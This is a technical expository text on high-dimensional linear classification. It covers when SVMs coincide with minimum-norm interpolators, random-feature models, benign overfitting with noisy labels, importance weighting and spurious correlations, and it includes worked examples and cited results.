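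Neither the logistic loss nor the squared loss always has the lower test error. In their plots the two are almost indistinguishable below κ*, and the logistic loss has the lower error whenever p exceeds n. Between κ* and 1 the squared loss can have the lower error, as it does in the table at κ = 0.5. If p is chosen to minimize the error for each loss, which loss does better depends on the data. For logistic labels with diminishing returns, the logistic loss had the lower minimum error at c = 2 and the squared loss at c = 5. With the signal fixed at s = 1, the errors at κ = 2 are 0.320 for the SVM and 0.342 for the squared loss, and by κ = 5 they differ by about 0.001.

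### Random features and width

Both data models so far limit how much overparameterisation can help, because the useful features run out. Random features, like those in the 2019 experiments of Belkin and colleagues, behave differently. Each input z has d measurements, and each of the p features is σ(v_j·z), where v_j is a random direction and σ is a nonlinear activation function. An SVM trained on these features is a neural network with one hidden layer of width p, whose first-layer weights never change.

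The features aren't Gaussian, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Montanari and colleagues got round this with the split that also explains triple descent, into a linear part and a remainder:

σ(t) = a·t + b·σ⊥(t),

after subtracting its average. Here a and b are constants, and σ⊥ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with t when t is standard normal. For the ReLU, a is 0.5 and b is about 0.30. They then replaced each remainder with independent Gaussian noise, which makes all the features Gaussian, and conjectured that the margin and test error would not change in the limit where n, p and d grow in proportion.

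If the conjecture is right, the activation function matters only through a and b. In simulations with ReLU features, n = 2d, and d of 200 and 400, the margins and errors matched the predictions. A quite different activation function, built to have the same a and b, gave plots hardly distinguishable from those for the ReLU.

In this model, the test error falls steadily as the width grows and is lowest in the limit of very wide networks. As in the hidden-variable model for regression, this happens because each new feature is one more noisy reading of the same d measurements.

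Montanari and colleagues also found what the infinitely wide classifier does. It has the same test error as a linear classifier on the d original measurements, with weights θ and an allowance u_i for each example, that maximises

min over i of [ a·y_i(θ·z_i) + b·u_i ], subject to ‖θ‖² + ‖u‖²/d = 1.

An example that θ gets wrong can still meet the margin if its allowance is large enough, but the allowances and θ count toward the same limit. This makes θ a soft-margin classifier, which allows some mistakes to get a better boundary. The allowances come from the noise in the features. When p is very large, the noise parts of any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so the weights can raise one example's score with almost no effect on the others. The wide network therefore labels every training example correctly, including those the linear classifier misclassifies, and still predicts as well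 as the linear classifier.

That result also shows that when n is only a constant multiple of d, the random-feature SVM is no better than a linear classifier on the raw inputs, however wide it is. The fall in test error with width shows that widening the model can act as a regulariser, but not that a network is learning a nonlinear rule.

### Proving that Gaussian features are enough

Several papers derived results that assumed the 2020 conjecture. Researchers first proved it for ridge regression, then for other losses that average over the training examples. Montanari and colleagues proved it for the SVM in 2023 with the universality theorem described in the previous section.

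The earlier proofs did not quite cover the SVM. For each target margin, let F be the smallest average squared shortfall that any w of length 1 can achieve. F is zero up to the maximum margin and positive beyond it. Since F comes from an average over examples, those proofs already implied that it is nearly the same for random features and for their Gaussian substitutes. But this does not imply that the maximum margins are close, because two curves can be nearly equal everywhere and still become positive at quite different points.

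The large number of support vectors closes this gap, because it makes the classifier itself an average over many examples.

For random features, the theorem assumes that the inputs are unstructured Gaussians and that the labels depend on one direction of the input, but real images satisfy neither condition.

### Other ways of measuring the length of w

The comparison theorem does not depend on the Euclidean length. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2020), in *The Performance Analysis of Generalized Margin Maximizer (GMM) on Separable Data*, replace ‖w‖ with any convex function ψ(w) and solve

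minimise ψ(w) subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

For independent Gaussian features, the solution's test error follows from five equations in five unknowns. The separability threshold is the same for every ψ because the constraints alone determine whether a solution exists, but the error beyond the threshold depends on ψ. If most of the true weights are zero, the natural choice of ψ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. If the true weights all have the same size and differ only in sign, the natural choice is the largest absolute value.

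Salehi and colleagues show that a ψ suited to the true weights can give a lower test error than the SVM. They present this as a challenge to Vapnik's argument that the maximum-margin classifier should be preferred. The advantage depends on knowing something about the true weights in advance. The SVM's margin is largest only in Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike and so suits a w* that could point anywhere.

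## When the support vector machine and minimum-norm interpolation are the same

By κ = 5 in the fixed-signal example, the SVM and the squared-loss classifier had almost the same test error. The two become alike because nearly every training point ends up as a support vector. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, quote a formula that Buhot and Gordon found for separable data with Gaussian features of equal variance. In the proportional limit with large κ,

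share of support vectors ≈ 1 − √(2/(πκ)) exp(−κ/2).

This gives 97 per cent at κ = 5 and 99.8 per cent at κ = 10.

If every training point is a support vector, as in the four-point example, the SVM is an exact regression fit to the labels. It is also the shortest such fit, because every exact fit satisfies the SVM's constraints and the SVM is the shortest vector that does. Researchers call this situation support vector proliferation.

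### A test for whether the two coincide

Let K = XXᵀ be the n × n matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, and suppose that the training inputs are linearly independent, which makes K invertible. The minimum-norm interpolator is then

w = Σ β_i x_i, with β = K⁻¹y.

Since y_i² = 1, we can write β_i x_i as (y_i β_i) y_i x_i. This is the form in the KKT conditions, with dual weights α_i = y_i β_i. The interpolator gives every point a score of exactly 1 after multiplying by its label, so it satisfies the SVM's constraints and no point lies beyond the margin. The only condition left is that no dual weight is negative. The two solutions therefore coincide when

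y_i (K⁻¹y)_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The converse also holds, because linearly independent inputs allow only one way of writing w as their combination. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that the condition is sufficient, and Hsu and colleagues added that it is necessary. (They require strict inequality because they count a point as a support vector only if its dual weight is positive. For continuous features, a weight of exactly zero has probability zero.)

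Perpendicular inputs always pass. K is then diagonal, with entries ‖x_i‖², so each dual weight is 1/‖x_i‖².

The points (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labelled +1, fail. For these,

K = [[1, 2], [2, 5]] and K⁻¹y = (3, −1).

For the training points (1, 0) and (2, 1), both labeled +1, the minimum-norm interpolator has weight vector 3(1, 0) − (2, 1) = (1, −1), which gives both points a score of 1. The SVM's weight vector is (1, 0), which gives them scores of 1 and 2. The SVM's margin is 1 and the interpolator's is 0.71. The SVM labels a new point at (1, 2) positive, while the interpolator labels it negative.

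The second point fails because the first one has already done more than enough for it. To see this in general, fit the interpolator to every point except x_i, and let z_i be y_i times the score that this fit gives to x_i. To include x_i, we must add a multiple of h, the component of x_i that is perpendicular to all the other inputs, since adding h changes no other score. The multiple that brings the score of x_i to its target is y_i(1 − z_i)/‖h‖², which gives

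α_i = (1 − z_i)/‖h‖².

So the dual weight is negative exactly when z_i > 1, which is when fitting the other points already gives x_i a score past its target and an exact fit has to bring the score back to the target. In the example, fitting (1, 0) alone gives (2, 1) a score of 2, so α_2 = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Fitting (2, 1) alone gives (1, 0) a score of 0.4, so α_1 = 0.6/0.2 = 3.

### Why it takes about 2n log n features

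With p = n continuous features, an exact fit already exists. The SVM usually coincides with the minimum-norm exact fit only when p is much larger than n, and we can use the quantities z_i to explain how much larger.

Take independent Gaussian features with variance 1 and labels that don't depend on them. If p is much larger than n, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and have squared length close to p. The interpolator of the other points is then close to Σ y_j x_j/p, whose squared length is about n/p = 1/κ. Because x_i is independent of that fit, z_i is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√κ. The largest of n independent standard normal numbers is about √(2 log n), so all the z_i stay below 1 when κ is above 2 log n, or

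p > 2n log n.

For 1,000 examples this is about 13,800 features, and for 50,000 examples about 1.1 million.

This argument ignores the dependence between the z_i, and it took three papers to replace it with a proof. Muthukumar and colleagues showed that p > 10n log n + n − 1 is enough, with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 1,000 examples, that is about 70,000 features. Hsu and colleagues proved that order n log n is enough for any independent features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, even when the labels depend on the features. They also proved a weaker result in the other direction, that for Gaussian features with p proportional to n, at least one point fails to be a support vector with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. Their proof considers only one training point, which is unlikely to be the one that fails.

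Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, closed the gap by analyzing many points at once. They proved that order n log n features are necessary as well as sufficient when the features are independent. For Gaussian features of equal variance, they confirmed that the threshold is about 2n log n features. They also showed that the two solutions go from almost never coinciding to almost always coinciding over a range of at most order n√(log n) features.

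They also simulated 40 to 100 examples with up to 1,000 features, running 400 trials at each size. The six feature distributions included coin flips and the Laplace distribution, whose tails are heavier than their theorems allow. The boundary fell in the same place for all six. Even with these small training sets, the remaining differences between distributions were consistent with shrinking like 1/√n.

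Because log n grows without bound, no fixed κ is large enough for every n. In the proportional limit, a small share of the training points always lies beyond the margin, so the SVM and the interpolator are close but not identical. This is why the exact formulas in the previous section gave different errors for the two losses at every κ.

If the features have unequal variances, a few high-variance features can make the inputs far from perpendicular, however many features there are. The relevant count is then the effective number of features, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance. Hsu and colleagues prove that every point is a support vector when this ratio is much larger than n log n and a second ratio, the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances, is much larger than n. Both ratios equal p when the variances are equal.

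### Kernels and the L1 margin

The assumption of independent features fits most feature maps poorly. A kernel method maps a few measurements to thousands of features, or infinitely many, and those features depend on each other. The KKT test still applies because it uses only K, whose entries the kernel gives directly.

Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed that the two methods can give the same solution in an experiment with dependent features. They fitted 32 evenly spaced points on a line with 2¹⁴ sine and cosine features whose variances fell off as 1/k^m, where k is the frequency. For m below 2, all 32 points were support vectors, and the support vector machine and minimum-norm interpolation produced the same curve. In one of their plots with a faster decay, only 18 points were support vectors and the curves visibly differed.

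Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, proved a version for kernels, including those with sine and cosine features. In their model, a label is positive with probability (1 + η(x))/2, where η(x) is between −1 and 1. They show that the fit to the other points gives x_i a score close to a shrunken copy of η(x_i), plus an error from the randomness of the labels. The shrunken copy has absolute value below 1, so every point passes the test if the error is small enough. The theorem for dependent features requires more features than the one for independent features, and in their main example it requires p to exceed n³.

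Another variation replaces the Euclidean length with the sum of absolute weights, which gives the L1 margin that boosting tends to increase. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that the classifier with the largest L1 margin equals the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights only when p is much larger than n log n. In their simulations with 20 to 60 examples, the transition to equality happened at larger p and more gradually than for the ordinary SVM. The simulations don't rule out that p has to grow exponentially with n for the two to be equal.

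### Training a classifier with the squared loss

When all training points are support vectors, gradient descent from zero converges to the same decision boundary on the squared loss as on the logistic loss, so the choice of loss affects only how fast it converges. The squared loss converges faster because, with p far above n, all the singular values of X are similar and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, whereas the logistic loss approaches its limiting direction at a rate of 1/log t.

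The agreement extends approximately to other losses. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that, when the dimension is high enough, gradient descent on general convex losses ends close to the direction of the minimum-norm interpolator, even though slowly decaying losses can lead to poor margins.

Most practitioners train classifiers with cross-entropy because they consider it a better stand-in for the number of mistakes. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares this habit to the earlier dominance of the hinge loss, when SVMs were the standard method. Experiments give the habit little support. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison by Rifkin, in which regularised least squares did about as well as the SVM across a wide range of problems. They also cite Hui and Belkin, who found that modern neural networks trained with the squared loss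 were more accurate on a majority of classification tasks. The linear theorem is consistent with these results but does not explain them, because the 2002 comparison used regularisation and neural networks learn their features.

The SVM is also easier to analyse when it coincides with the minimum-norm interpolator. It then has the interpolator's closed form, so its test error can be studied with the tools of linear regression, including for features with very unequal variances, without the systems of equations from the previous section. Results for the interpolator apply to the SVM only where the KKT test passes. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026), for example, analyses a classifier that interpolates the labels and states that it is not the hard-margin SVM.

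### The right sign with the wrong size

Muthukumar and colleagues used the closed form to compare regression and classification on the same inputs. In their model, p grows as a power of n with exponent greater than 1, so κ grows too. A group of favoured features, far fewer than n, each have variance λ, and the others have variance close to 1. The true target is one of the favoured features, rescaled to variance 1. The regression labels are its values, and the classification labels are only its signs.

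They prove three different outcomes for the minimum-norm interpolator as n grows. Translated into κ and λ, with "much larger" meaning larger by a power of n, they are:

| Variance of the favoured features | Regression error | Classification error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ much larger than κ | 0 | 0 |
| λ between √κ and κ, far from both | 1 | 0 |
| λ much smaller than √κ | 1 | 1/2 |

Always predicting zero gives a regression error of 1, and guessing gives a classification error of 1/2. In the middle row, the interpolator is useless for regression but nearly perfect as a classifier.

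The reason is that its prediction on a new input has the form

S·(true target) + C·(independent noise),

where both the target and the noise are standard normal. Muthukumar and colleagues call S the survival of the signal and C the contamination by the other features. The two errors are

regression error = (1 − S)² + C²,

classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(S/C).

Regression needs S close to 1 and C close to 0, but classification needs only that S be much larger than C, even if both are tiny, because shrinking a prediction toward zero does not change its sign.

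A model from Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, makes both quantities easy to calculate. Every training input has the same signal coordinate, √λ, and the label 1. Its other p coordinates are nuisance, with squared length p, and the nuisance parts of different inputs are perpendicular. So K has p + λ on the diagonal and λ everywhere else, and K⁻¹y has every entry equal to 1/(p + λn). All the entries are positive, so the SVM and the interpolator coincide. Adding up the inputs with these weights gives

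S = λ/(κ + λ) and C = √κ/(κ + λ), so S/C = λ/√κ.

S is close to 1 only if λ is much larger than κ, while S/C is large as soon as λ is much larger than √κ. These are the two boundaries in the table above. For example, with 50,000 nuisance features and λ = 100, the errors on new Gaussian inputs are:

| Examples n | κ | Survival S | Regression error | Classification error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
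| 5,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 25% |

With 50 examples, the predictions are about eleven times too small, and the regression is barely better than predicting zero. The classifier still gets nine out of ten new inputs right. The predictions are small because the input vectors are so long that very little weight is enough to fit a label of 1. Nearly all of the fit to the training labels comes from the 50,000 nuisance coordinates, and a new input's nuisance coordinates are nearly orthogonal to those of any training example.

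Ranade and Sahai study how to improve the regression. Multiplying the 50-example solution by 10 lowers its error from 0.83 to 0.09, but it then predicts 10 for every training example, where the label is 1. They show that when λ is between √κ and κ, every predictor that is a combination of the training inputs and has a small test error fits the training data worse than predicting zero does. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate finds such a predictor.

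The results for the interpolator carry over to the SVM in most cases of interest. In the model with favoured features, the total variance divided by the largest variance is about p/λ, so Hsu and colleagues' condition holds when λ is well below κ/log n. This range covers the whole regime in which classification succeeds and regression fails. All training points are then support vectors, so Cortes and Vapnik's bound on the test error is 100 per cent, while the true error tends to zero. Kaushik and colleagues show that, under their label model, the two solutions can also coincide when λ is larger than κ, where regression succeeds too.

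In a simulation by Muthukumar and colleagues with 529 examples and 12,167 features (κ = 23), of which 23 were favoured, the SVM and the interpolator had very similar classification errors throughout. All the points became support vectors once λ fell to about 6.6. The boundaries between the three regimes are at λ = 23 and λ = 4.8, and the errors changed gradually across them.

Real labels are signs, so they omit the size of the target, which Ranade and Sahai's model keeps. For Gaussian targets, fitting signs instead of values multiplies the survival by √(2/π), about 0.8. Labels that are wrong at random with probability ν multiply it by a further 1 − 2ν. Both factors are positive when ν < 1/2, so they weaken the signal without reversing it.

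The lost scale matters when a trained classifier is used for regression. LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) prove in *Task Shift* that the interpolator of ±1 labels cannot recover the target's values for all signal strengths, even when it classifies perfectly. However, if only t features matter, then under certain conditions on the variances those features still receive the t largest weights, despite the shrinkage. One can therefore select them using the classification data, then fit their true weights by ordinary least squares on m examples with real-valued targets. The resulting error is of order t/m, independent of p. If the targets are noiseless, t examples are enough to recover the weights exactly.

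## Noisy labels, rare groups and shortcuts: when maximising the margin helps or harms

In high dimensions a classifier can fit an unusual training example with little effect on its other predictions, because the features that fit that example barely matter for any other input. This makes benign overfitting possible when the example is mislabelled. But when the example comes from a rare group in which a common pattern fails, fitting it this way leaves the classifier relying on that pattern, so it misclassifies the rest of the group.

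### An average that fits wrong labels

Take two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction, so that ‖μ‖ is the distance s in the earlier formulas. Each training label is wrong with probability ν. The averaging classifier adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ y_i x_i.

After the multiplication, a correctly labelled example is μ plus a vector of p standard normal numbers, and a wrongly labelled one is −μ plus such a vector. The score of a training example is its inner product with the whole sum. The example's own term contributes its squared length, about p. Right labels outnumber wrong ones by about (1 − 2ν)n, so the other examples push the score of a wrongly labelled example down by (1 − 2ν)n‖μ‖²:

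score of a wrongly labelled example ≈ p − (1 − 2ν) n‖μ‖².

Chance inner products between the noise vectors add an error of about √(np). The classifier therefore fits every label, right or wrong, when p is much larger than both n‖μ‖² and n log n.

For a new input, the error measured against the true class is Q(w·μ/‖w‖). This is the earlier formula Q(ρs), which Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove for any linear classifier. Here w·μ is about (1 − 2ν)n‖μ‖², and ‖w‖² is about (1 − 2ν)²n²‖μ‖² + np, so the error is Q(r) with

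r² = (1 − 2ν)² n‖μ‖⁴ / ((1 − 2ν)² n‖μ‖² + p).

When p is much larger than n‖μ‖², this is close to (1 − 2ν)² n‖μ‖⁴/p, so the classifier predicts well if n‖μ‖⁴/p is large. In terms of κ, fitting every label and predicting well requires

‖μ‖² ≪ κ ≪ ‖μ‖⁴.

This range is empty unless ‖μ‖ is large, so the classes must barely overlap.

For example, let n = 100, p = 10,000 and ‖μ‖² = 25, with ten wrong labels. A wrongly labelled example has squared length 10,025. The other 99 examples, 90 labelled correctly and 9 wrongly, subtract (90 − 9) × 25 = 2,025 from its score. The score is therefore about 8,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,100, which puts it about seven standard deviations above zero. Correctly labelled examples score about 12,000, so the classifier fits all 100 labels.

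On new inputs, w·μ is about 80 × 25 = 2,000 and ‖w‖² is about 80² × 25 + 100 × 10,000 = 1,160,000. This gives r = 1.86 and a clean test error of 3.2 per cent. If the ten wrong labels were corrected, the error would be 1.3 per cent. Flipping one label changes the average score of a new input by only 2‖μ‖² = 50, out of about 2,000. The angle between w and μ is 68 degrees, but the classes are far enough apart that the error is still low.

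### How the support vector machine compares with the average

In this example every training point is a support vector, so the SVM is the minimum-norm interpolator. If we ignore the chance inner products, its dual weights are

(1/p) (1 ∓ (1 − 2ν)n‖μ‖²/(p + n‖μ‖²)),

with the minus sign for right labels and the plus sign for wrong ones. That is 0.84/p and 1.16/p. The SVM puts more weight on the wrong labels because the other examples pull their scores down, and an exact fit has to make up the difference. Its clean test error is about 4.4 per cent, slightly worse than the average's.

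Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, prove that the SVM becomes a nearly uniform average when the training inputs are close to perpendicular. Suppose the inputs have equal length, and their squared length is at least c·n times the largest inner product between any two of them, with c ≥ 3. Then every dual weight is positive, and the largest is at most 1 + 2/(c − 2) times the smallest, a factor that is 3 at c = 3 and tends to 1 as c grows. This condition is much stricter than the example needs. With 100 training examples and ‖μ‖² = 25, meeting it would require more than a million features.

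As the ridge penalty grows, the direction of the ridge classifier moves from the interpolator to the average. Wang and Thrampoulidis show that when no direction has much more variance than the rest, their bound on the test error falls steadily with the penalty, so the average does best. The ranking can reverse when one nuisance direction has very large variance. They simulated 30 examples in which one direction had ten times the total variance of all the others, and for large p the unpenalised interpolator was the best of the ridge family. An exact fit needs only a tiny weight on such a direction, whereas the average gives it full weight, which adds its noise to new predictions.

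### Theorems for the SVM itself

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved a bound for the SVM trained on noisy labels. Their classes have means ±μ, and the noise around them consists of independent components, possibly rotated, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An adversary may choose which labels are wrong, up to a small constant fraction ν. If p is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, and ‖μ‖² is at least a large constant times log n, then with high probability

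test error ≤ ν + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where the test labels are also noisy and c is a positive constant. For the error to approach ν, ‖μ‖⁴ must grow faster than p while ‖μ‖² grows no faster than p/n. The number of examples can stay fixed.

The proof follows gradient descent on the exponential loss. At w = 0 every example has the same loss. If the inputs were exactly perpendicular and equally long, each step would lower all the losses at the same rate. When the inputs are nearly perpendicular, an example with a larger loss than the others also has a larger gradient, and because its squared length is about p, its loss then falls faster than theirs. No loss exceeds another by more than a constant factor, so a small share of wrong labels can never dominate the updates. The component of w along μ therefore grows at each step in proportion to the total loss.

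To bound the length of w, Chatterji and Long add up the lengths of the individual contributions, as if they all pointed the same way. Nearly perpendicular vectors add up to something about √n times shorter. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, recover this factor by working from the interpolator's formula instead. Their model has no flipped labels, so the only noise is the overlap between the classes. If p is at least a large constant times n² and n√(log n)‖μ‖, and ‖μ‖ exceeds a constant, then for equal variances

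test error ≤ exp(−c n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p)).

The exponent has the same form as r² for the averaging classifier without wrong labels. Both ‖μ‖ and n‖μ‖⁴/p must grow for the bound to approach zero. There are also lower bounds with the same exponent up to constants, so for Gaussian classes the upper bound can't be improved much.

The analysis also covers unequal variances, which can make the task easier. Suppose the k-th variance falls off as k^(−α) and n is a large constant. For α below 1/2, ‖μ‖ must grow faster than p^(1/4 − α/2). For α between 1/2 and 1, any growth in ‖μ‖ is enough, however many features there are. The error is also lower when μ lies along a direction of low variance.

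Wang and Thrampoulidis brought randomly flipped labels into this sharper kind of bound, for Gaussian classes with equal variances and a small ν. They need p to exceed constant multiples of n log n and n‖μ‖², which is a much weaker requirement than n² log n. All training points are then support vectors, and for large κ and ‖μ‖ the test error is at most about

ν + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/κ).

So κ must grow, ‖μ‖⁴ must grow faster than κ, and ‖μ‖² must stay below a constant multiple of κ. These are the same conditions as for the average.

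### Where overfitting stops being benign

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, determined where the window closes on the side of weak signals. For Gaussian noise, p much larger than n² and a fixed rate of wrong labels, the excess error tends to zero if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than κ, and provably does not if it grows no faster. They drop the upper limit on ‖μ‖ and allow noise with heavier tails and inputs of unequal length. The excess error depends on a sum of three terms,

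ν/κ + 1/‖μ‖² + κ/‖μ‖⁴,

and is small exactly when the sum is small. A stronger signal shrinks the last two terms but not ν/κ, which comes from the wrong labels.

Their theorem makes ν/κ vanish by requiring p to be much larger than n². In the proportional limit κ is fixed, and the margin equation from the exact analysis, with flipped labels added, becomes

(1 − ν) E[(γ − ρ‖μ‖ − G)₊²] + ν E[(γ + ρ‖μ‖ − G)₊²] = (1 − ρ²)κ.

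With κ = 2, ν = 0.1 and ‖μ‖ tending to infinity, the largest γ occurs at ρ‖μ‖ = 1.87. The SVM then misclassifies 3.1 per cent of clean test examples, although the classes don't overlap and the best classifier makes no mistakes. A larger signal component would put the wrongly labelled points further on the wrong side, and the remaining directions could then fit them only with a smaller margin. Overlap between the classes has a similar effect even without wrong labels, as in the earlier fixed-signal case.

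Chatterji and Long simulated how useless features affect test error with 100 training examples, 10 per cent of them wrongly labelled. Each of 50 features agreed with the true class more often than not, and the rest were coin flips. When the 50 features were more informative, the test error dipped and then climbed slowly as the total number of features, p, rose from 100 to 3,000. The error stayed constant when the number of useful features grew like √p, and approached the noise level when it grew like p^0.55 or p^0.65. The error can therefore approach the noise level even when the share of useful features tends to zero.

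Adding an intercept gives all the inputs a common component, which makes them less perpendicular to one another and somewhat tightens the conditions for benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) proves that benign overfitting is still possible, under extra conditions that are most demanding when labels are noisy. For noise with equal variances, the threshold does not change.

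### Why reweighting examples does not change the limit

When some classes or groups are rare, a standard remedy is to multiply the loss of their examples by a larger weight. On separable data this has no effect on where gradient descent ends. Late in training, an example with weight c_i and score z_i has loss

c_i exp(−z_i) = exp(−(z_i − log c_i)),

so the weight is worth a fixed number of score units, 5.5 for a weight of 256. As in the earlier four-point example with unequal weights, this offset becomes negligible as the scores grow.

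Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same behaviour in neural networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of test images, compared with 78 per cent for networks that differed only in their random seed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. The effect of the weights also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)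 repeated several of the experiments with consistent results.

A penalty on ‖w‖² restored some of the effect. This fits the theory, because the penalty keeps the scores finite, so the offset log c_i matters. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton object that the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and practitioners have no way to know which strength gives the intended weighting.

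Reweighting can still help before training reaches its limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain Byrd and Lipton's finding through the implicit bias of gradient descent. Their analysis also shows that suitable weights can speed up convergence on imbalanced data, according to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025). *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the early phase of training and reports that combining weights with early stopping has helped in experiments.

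### Shortcuts and rare groups

Some features predict the label in most of the training data but are not part of what the label describes. For instance, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier that uses the background will fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, divided the data into groups by label and background and recorded the error in the group where it was highest.

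In one study, every model was trained with weights that gave each group equal total influence. On a bird dataset with random features, the lowest worst-group error, 26.6 per cent, came from a model with 90 features that did not fit all its training data. Models that did fit it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 per cent. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were rare. The worst-group error was 25.6 per cent for the narrowest network and above 60 per cent for the networks that fitted the training data. The average error fell with model size on both datasets, so a double descent curve of average error would not have shown the larger models' higher worst-group error.

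A version of their linear model shows the mechanism. Each example has a core feature y + G, where G is standard normal, and a shortcut feature a = ±1 that equals the label in 95 per cent of examples. It also has a very large number of noise features, with total squared length σ². The noise vectors of different examples are practically perpendicular, so raising one example's score by d adds d²/σ² to ‖w‖² and affects no other example. The SVM therefore chooses the core weight w_1 and the shortcut weight w_2 to minimise

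w_1² + w_2² + (1/σ²) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w_1 core_i + w_2 a_i))².

The last term is the amount added by memorising the examples that the two real features leave short of a score of 1, and with many examples it dominates the sum. The average squared shortfall is 0.19 with the shortcut alone, nearly all of it from the minority, and 0.46 with the core feature alone, because that feature is noisy for everyone. The minimum, 0.14, is at w_1 = 0.47 and w_2 = 0.84. A new minority example then has a score of 0.47(1 + G) − 0.84, which is negative 79 per cent of the time. The classifier still gets all its minority training examples right by memorising, just as the averaging classifier fits wrong labels.

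| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, no noise features, no weights | 0.7% | 68% | 4% |
| Logistic regression, no noise features, groups weighted equally | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| SVM with noise features, any weights | 0.3% | 79% | 4% |
| SVM with noise features, equal group sizes | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Unweighted logistic regression has the lowest average error any classifier can reach here, so the shortcut is useful as long as new data resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on data from the same source. Overparameterisation does harm because weighting the groups equally no longer works. Equal weighting reduces the minority error to 16 per cent when the model can't fit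 all its data, but has no effect when it can.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the general point by comparing the lengths of separators. The shortest separator that ignores the core feature has a squared length of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples. Any separator that ignores the shortcut has a squared length of at least a multiple of n. They then show that, with enough noise features, the SVM's worst-group error is at least 2/3, while reweighted logistic regression without noise features can stay below 1/4. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with at least 100 minority examples making up at most about one in 2,000 of the data. In simulations with 10 per cent minority examples, the worst-group error was 28.5 per cent for the best small model and about 55 per cent for very large ones. When the groups were equal in size or the shortcut was less informative,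 larger models had lower worst-group error.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of similar memorisation in deep networks. Disturbing a small set of critical neurons sharply reduced accuracy on minority groups but barely affected the majority. This fits the linear account, although a network has no separate block of noise features.

### Remedies that change the limit

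Removing majority examples changes the SVM because it removes constraints. Sagawa and colleagues discarded random examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4 per cent of CelebA. A large network trained on that remainder had an average error of 11.1 per cent and a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 11.3 and 25.6 per cent for the best small network, trained on all the data with weighted examples. After this undersampling, larger models did better on both measures. In the linear example, equal groups make the shortcut uninformative, so w_2 = 0. The drawback is the lost data, which matters most when the smallest group has very few examples. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) analyses the benefits and drawbacks of undersampling for the maximum-margin classifier.

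Another remedy keeps all the data and asks for different margins. Replace the logistic loss by

log(1 + exp(−z_i/Δ_i)),

where Δ_i depends on the example's class or group. This is the ordinary logistic loss on inputs divided by Δ_i, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly. Gradient descent approaches the shortest w with

y_i(w·x_i) ≥ Δ_i for every i.

A constant added to the score inside the exponential would act like a weight, and its effect would fade during training, but a factor that multiplies the score stays in the constraints. Take a positive point at 3 and a negative one at −3, with a constant feature for the intercept. With equal margins, gradient descent approaches a boundary at 0. Setting Δ = 2 for the positive point moves the boundary to −1/3, which gives the positive class more room. Weighting that point's loss instead leaves the boundary at 0, whatever the weight.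 In the shortcut example, requiring a score of about 11 from minority examples and 1 from the rest brings w_2 to zero and the error to 16 per cent in both groups.

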